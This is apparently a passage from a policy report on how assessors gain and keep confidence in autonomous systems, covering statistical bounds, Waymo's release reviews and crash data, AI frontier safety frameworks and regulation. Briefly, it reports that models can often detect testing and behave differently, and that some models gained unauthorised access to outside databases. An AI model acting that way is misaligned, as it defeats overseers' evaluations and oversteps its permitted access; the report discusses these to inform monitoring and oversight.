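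Late feedback weakens the bound further. If the company discovers each flaw only after 500 more decisions, the bound on the average over 1,000 decisions rises by about 50 percentage points, which makes it nearly useless. Overman and Bayati say the method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and recommend monitoring individual actions as well.

### How much of an old record still counts

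After a change, an assessor can sometimes keep part of a long clean record as evidence, rather than all or none of it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) shows how to do this for a driverless car that has driven through a winter and is about to drive through a summer in the same city. The software stays the same, but the share of difficult situations, such as rain and darkness, falls from 14% to 9%.

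For each season, the assessor starts out 80% confident that the car fails in at most one situation in 10,000. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. Like the confidence horizon, the method uses worst-case assumptions about everything else. It calculates how confident the assessor can be that the car fails in at most one summer situation in 1,000.

After 200 clean summer situations and no winter record, the answer is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter situations raises it to about 89.9%, only as much as about 120 more clean summer situations would. Beyond that it levels off, because more winter driving can't show whether summer has dangers of its own. Part of the assessor's doubt therefore remains however long the winter record is.

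The exact figures need some caution. The paper gives 84.4% as the lowest possible confidence after 200 summer situations without a failure, but an assessor who holds the stated beliefs could be only about 83% confident. This happens if the assessor starts out thinking there is an 80% chance that the car fails once in 10,000 summer situations and a 20% chance that it fails slightly more than once in 1,000. The paper also contains no real driving data and leaves software updates to future work.

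For the database agent, this supports giving partial credit for its record when the same agent and guard move to a second database, provided someone can explain why the second database is no riskier than the first. It does not justify carrying the record over to a new model.

### What the logs leave out

A record is also less useful if it doesn't show what kind of failure occurred. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a driverless car's safety monitor, which can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a real danger. The missing detail makes no difference as long as the monitor never fails, but it makes a very large difference after a single failure.

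In one example, the assessor requires 95% confidence in a very low failure rate and reaches it after about 900 billion decisions without a failure. Then the monitor fails once. If the log records only "failure", about ten billion more clean decisions restore the lost confidence. If the log records the type of failure, and the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type, restoring confidence takes about ten trillion. Without such minimums, no number of clean decisions is enough, because the assessor's confidence may have depended on one type of failure being practically impossible, and a single failure of that type would disprove this.

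The assessor with the vague log also assumes the worst about everything unknown, but is still far too optimistic because the calculation treats all failures as the same. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the detailed calculation for every combination of failure types that the log allows, and using the lowest result. It's better to record the details in the first place. For the database agent, the log should show whether each failure altered the wrong rows or destroyed data, which version of the model was running, and whether the change was reversible.

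Even with a good log, these results hold only until the software or its surroundings change significantly, unless the assessor's model accounts for the change. Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the assessment as new evidence comes in, including after each update.

### Expiry, revocation and monitoring

An overseer can build these limits into the approval. A limit on the amount of use fits the evidence better than an expiry date, which is simpler but has little to do with why guarantees fail. If 1,000 clean changes support 1,000 more, the approval should lapse after those 1,000, whether they take a month or three days. It should also lapse whenever the supplier updates the model or someone widens the agent's permissions. If its contract requires the supplier to announce these changes in advance, the company won't have to wait for a failure to learn of them.

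Revocation ends an approval early because of something the overseer has learned. It works best as a rule the company writes beforehand, such as "stop if the guard ever fails to restore a copy", because people under pressure to continue can find reasons to delay stopping. One example is OpenAI's rule that a training run pauses if nobody acknowledges a priority alert. Someone must also be able to stop the system quickly, and stopping must be safe. Conformal Decision Theory similarly requires a safe setting to fall back on.

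Monitoring helps the overseer decide when to revoke permission, but some shifts show up much sooner than others. If irreversible changes go from 2% of requests to 50%, about ten of the next 20 requests will be irreversible, and anyone who counts them will notice. If an unannounced update instead makes the agent fail on one in ten irreversible changes while they still make up 2% of requests, the first such failure comes after 500 requests on average (1/(0.02 × 0.1)), and without a guard the data is already lost when the overseer sees it. Watching results is therefore good enough for reversible changes, but irreversible ones need a guard or a person's approval from the start.

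Repeated checking undermines ordinary conformal guarantees for the same reason it undermines ordinary statistical tests. *Time-uniform conformal and PAC prediction* (Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla, 2026) constructs prediction sets whose expected coverage stays at the required level whenever the analyst chooses to look, even if the data influences that choice. An overseer can then review the agent every day without weakening the guarantee.

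A one-time certificate is no guarantee for a system that behaves differently once assessment ends. Many current models can often detect when they are being tested, so the company should check a random sample of the agent's ordinary work for as long as the agent is in use, without giving it any sign of which changes are in the sample.

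## How do real release decisions combine advance evidence with later results?

A company that frequently updates its system can't rely on a single approval, because each update weakens the evidence behind that approval. Waymo has published an unusually full account of how it handles this with its driverless taxis. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company holds a review before releasing a software update that affects safety, moving into a new area or introducing a new type of vehicle. After the release, it publishes how often its cars crash.

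### Waymo's twelve criteria

Favarò and colleagues, who work at Waymo, set out the twelve criteria for this review in their 2025 paper:

| Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and whether engineers have dealt with them |
| Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be, and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement |
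| Collision avoidance | How well the car copes when other road users cause a conflict, compared with a model of human behaviour |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff have to retrieve |
| Rules of the road | How reliably the car obeys traffic law |
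| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour around pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity situations | Performance where injuries would be serious, and how often staff still discover new situations of this kind |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, ranked by the worst harm they could plausibly do |
| Risk management | Risks that remain above "very low" after engineers have tried to reduce them |
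| Field safety | Whether staff can spot new dangers after launch and suspend the service |

Favarò and colleagues don't combine the twelve results into one figure, because they think nobody can yet calculate the total risk of such a complex system. Reviewers weigh the results together, and no criterion automatically outranks the others.

The list includes both averages and single events. A single event has been enough to block a release or restrict a service already running.

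The paper gives no numerical thresholds. Waymo sets a target for each criterion before each review, and has described elsewhere how it sets some of them. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree on what to measure before they agree on minimum values. That order makes sense, but it means readers of the paper learn what Waymo measures without learning how bad a result would have to be to stop a release.

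### Predicting crashes from near misses

Serious crashes are too rare in testing for Waymo to predict their rate from counts alone, so it also uses near misses. It collects collisions and near misses from test drives and earlier operations, and simulates how such events could have turned out differently. It then combines the real and simulated collisions into a rate per million miles for each severity level.

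As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose there were one collision and 40 near misses over 2 million miles, and simulations suggest that 5% of the near misses would have become collisions with the new software. That makes 1 + 2 = 3 collisions, or 1.5 per million miles. If the true share is 10%, the total is five collisions, or 2.5 per million miles. The near misses add a lot of information, but the prediction now depends on how accurate the simulator is.

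Waymo compares the predicted rate with an adjusted rate for human drivers. Reviewers also consider how confident they can be in the difference, whether the new version is worse than earlier ones, and how it behaves in particular kinds of encounter. The prediction is made before the release, but it is an average over all the miles the fleet will drive.

### Who approves a release

Each method has an owner, who recommends targets and writes a report on the new version. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then approves both the targets and the release.

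The board also decides how to release the software. It can exclude difficult conditions, such as dense fog, or introduce the software gradually across the fleet. It can cap the fleet's total miles and divide them among cities according to how well Waymo understands each one. If the predicted rate is one serious crash per 100 million miles, a cap of 5 million miles limits the expected number of serious crashes to 0.05. Staff can then compare the early results with the prediction before the board raises the cap.

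A separate team at Waymo prepares the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. This separation should catch some mistakes, but everyone involved works for Waymo, and outsiders have no vote on the release.

### Results after 271 million miles

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

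| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals reflect only chance variation in Waymo's crashes and do not include uncertainty in the human crash rate.

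The injury comparison depends partly on how many human crashes go unreported. Waymo uses a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction from 82% to 74%. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than expected either way. But Waymo's announcement of September 24, 2026 said that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. Without the adjustment the difference is about 513 crashes, so 841 is a central estimate and not a minimum.

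The human rate also explains most of the difference between cities. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Its own rates in the two cities are fairly similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49. A prediction of how many people the cars will injure in a new city should therefore use Waymo's own rate as well as the percentage.

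Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths.

### What the crash record can correct

Most of these results pool every software version that Waymo has used, so the public average could barely change after a serious mistake in one update. Suppose the next update doubles the rate of injury crashes, and the cars drive 10 million miles before anyone notices. There would be about 13 injury crashes instead of 7, but the pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.70 per million miles.

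Comparing each version with its own prediction works much better. If Waymo had predicted 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, it would expect six in 10 million miles. If that prediction were right, twelve or more crashes would happen only about 2% of the time, so twelve would be a good reason to restrict the release.

The same 10 million miles are too few to judge serious injuries, because human drivers would have only about two serious-injury crashes over that distance. Even if the new version had none, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its rate at 0.3 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.21. It would take about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that the new version has a lower rate than human drivers. Until then, Waymo has to rely on its simulations, the more common minor crashes and a close look at each serious crash.

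Waymo says it uses the crash data to check its predictions. However, neither the 2025 paper nor the crash page gives the predicted rates, so readers can compare Waymo with human drivers but can't tell how accurate its predictions were. Waymo also says the crash comparison isn't meant to settle whether a version is "safe enough". It decides that before release, using its criteria and safety case.

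### Checks by outsiders

American companies must report crashes involving driverless cars to the federal road safety agency, so other researchers can check part of Waymo's record. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, does this using reports from July 2021 to December 2024.

The main difficulty was that driverless car companies had to report even tiny bumps, while human drivers often report nothing. The researchers reduced 1,692 reports to 977 separate incidents, then excluded those that were not crashes, did not happen on public roads or happened under manual control. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about the same incident in an ordinary car. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%.

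By this measure, Waymo's driverless cars had a crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often. The judgement about calling the police is subjective, but at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and all three discussed any case without that agreement. The researchers also warn that reading every report will become impractical as fleets grow.

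The researchers still needed Waymo's own mileage figures, which it publishes voluntarily. Waymo would have to overstate its mileage about threefold to erase a 68% advantage, so relying on its figures is a minor worry for the main result. No national rule requires companies to report mileage, and the others publish very little or none, so outsiders can count their crashes but can't calculate a crash rate.

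*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. If a company reduces one type of crash more than it reduces crashes overall, that type becomes a smaller share of the total. In Waymo's figures, collisions between vehicles at junctions make up about 39% of the injury crashes expected with human drivers, but only 8% of Waymo's. The study's results agree with this pattern. However, doubling the number of crashes of every type would leave the mix unchanged, so the method can't show whether driverless cars crash less often.

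### What AI developers commit to in advance

Frontier AI developers also publish documents meant to guide their decisions. A *frontier safety framework* describes how a company will look for severe risks and what it will do about them. A *system card* accompanies a particular model and describes its intended uses and limitations.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The paper argues that a company should first state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm, and then pair each level of danger with a level of protection. For example, if tests show that a model can guide a beginner through making a known pathogen, the framework might require filters that stop 99.9% of such requests, with an explanation of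 why that keeps the risk within the limit. A company that can't reach that level of protection should pause development or deployment until it can.

None of the twelve frameworks came close to this. The researchers scored each one on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new science.

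The rules for deciding whether to proceed were especially vague. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". It was also unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%, though Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audits.

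These scores measure what companies had written down by December 2025. A company may act more or less carefully than its framework requires, and scoring the documents involved judgement. Some practices have changed since then. For example, OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026 name leaders who can veto a training run. But outsiders have little other evidence for predicting whether a company will stop, and the wording "may consider" allows the company either to stop or to continue.

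Waymo doesn't publish its thresholds either, but it does describe who sets its targets, when they set them and who approves them. It also publishes results that would eventually show whether a target for common kinds of crash was badly chosen.

### Anthropic's decisions in November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model because it judged that security and alignment needed more work, not because of a particular incident. Outsiders can check that six weeks have passed, but they can't tell whether security has improved enough unless Anthropic publishes a way to measure it.

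Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. This condition is easier to test, because testers can send the filters thousands of forbidden requests and count how many get through. If 3,000 varied attempts all fail, the rule of three puts the success rate of similar attempts below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This limit doesn't apply to methods of attack that the testers didn't think of, and attackers will look for those. Outsiders could check whether the condition had been met only if Anthropic also stated in advance how good the filters have to be.

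The 14-day wait before each new model can help with capabilities research is an experiment, according to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It resembles Waymo's gradual rollouts, in that people can gain experience with the system before they use it where mistakes could matter more. How much they learn depends on how closely they watch. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in 10,000 tasks, and staff check 1,000 tasks a day. Over 14 days they have about a 75% chance of seeing it at least once:

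1 − 0.9999¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.75.

If staff check only 100 tasks a day, the chance is about 13%. The number of tasks they check would therefore be more informative than the number of days.

Anthropic had temporarily changed its pace earlier in the year. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that those changes were a good first step. But Adler wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". The November decisions only partly meet that request. They are more specific than "may consider", but one company chose them and can end them on its own.

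### What governments ask for

Authorities can ask for evidence before a release, reports afterwards, or both. The main arrangements for frontier AI divide up like this:

| | In advance | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A safety framework that meets set criteria, from companies that sign the code of practice | Evaluation of models, limits on market access, and fines |
| California | A published safety framework, which also covers models that a company uses internally | Reports of serious incidents, and fines for breaking the company's own framework |
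| US federal government | Voluntary access to leading models before release | Case-by-case action, such as export controls |

Under the EU's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks can show they meet their legal duties by signing the code of practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has also been able to test a company's evidence by evaluating models itself, restrict models' access to the market, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

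The fines in California's law, SB 53, encourage companies to write vague frameworks unless regulators insist on detail. A company can owe up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. A promise to "consider" pausing is much harder to break than a promise to pause above a stated risk.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to check them. New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks. California still has to decide how detailed companies' safety frameworks must be and how to sort through incident reports. Singer and colleagues also want the state to get better at evaluating models.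 They argue that better evidence now will lead to better rules later, since lawmakers may act too late if they wait for certainty or lock in bad rules if they act early.

The federal system depends more on discretion. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as a licensing system in practice. When a government can stop a release without publishing a standard, companies have to guess what evidence would satisfy it.

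Amodei wants the order to go further. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic's proposal combines evidence from before and after a release, The Decoder reports. Companies would publish system cards for high-risk models, issue a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. They would also have to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from picking the most lenient one, and the authorities could block risky models. Critics suspect Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its own position, but the proposal would add an evaluator the company didn't choose, which even Waymo's published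 process lacks.

### Why driving is easier to check

A Waymo release has a defined *operating domain*, the set of places, roads and conditions where the car may drive. If the domain excludes snow, the reviewers don't need evidence about snow, and staff can keep the cars off the road when it falls. A frontier model has no comparable boundary. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that a model's abilities depend on the prompts, tools and other software used with it. Risk managers normally begin by listing a product's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, but most organisations don't list the misuses of their AI systems systematically.

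Developers can create narrower domains for particular uses, and software can enforce a domain such as "this agent may update addresses in this database," as permissions did for the database agent. But a company that releases a model to the public can't test every use in advance, or test the model under conditions that customers will create later.

Driving also has an established human benchmark. Researchers disagree about how to adjust for unreported crashes, but they agree that injuries per mile are worth comparing. The right comparison for frontier AI is much less clear. A coding agent could be compared with a human programmer, but no human employee answers chemistry questions from millions of strangers at once.

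Stelling and colleagues found that several companies instead measure risk relative to their competitors. This benchmark can shift as competitors change their standards. If every company allows itself 10% more risk than its rivals currently accept, after ten rounds the accepted risk is about 2.6 times its original level. Waymo's comparison with human drivers doesn't have this problem, because a competitor's lower standards don't make human drivers more dangerous.

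Perhaps Waymo's biggest advantage is that crashes are frequent enough to count. Human drivers in its cities are in an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, and Waymo's cars about once every 1.5 million. With a large fleet, a mistaken prediction about injuries shows up quickly. The disasters that frontier frameworks are meant to prevent are too rare for this. Showing from experience alone that a company has less than a 1% chance of causing one in a year would take about 300 similar years without one. These disasters are also too severe, because the first evidence that a prediction was wrong could be the disaster itself.

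AI developers could use near misses as Waymo does. Singer and colleagues mention models that exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Companies could count such events and estimate what share would have caused severe harm if a safeguard had failed. That share is hard to estimate because nobody has a tested model of how an unauthorised login leads to a catastrophe, whereas Waymo can check its simulations of minor crashes against real ones.

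Even so, the counts would help an overseer see whether a new model behaves worse than the last, provided companies also report how much people use it. Suppose reported incidents rise from 100 to 200 in a year. The rate doubled if usage stayed the same, but fell by a third if usage tripled. Without usage figures, regulators would have the same problem researchers already have with most driverless car companies, which report their crashes but not their miles.
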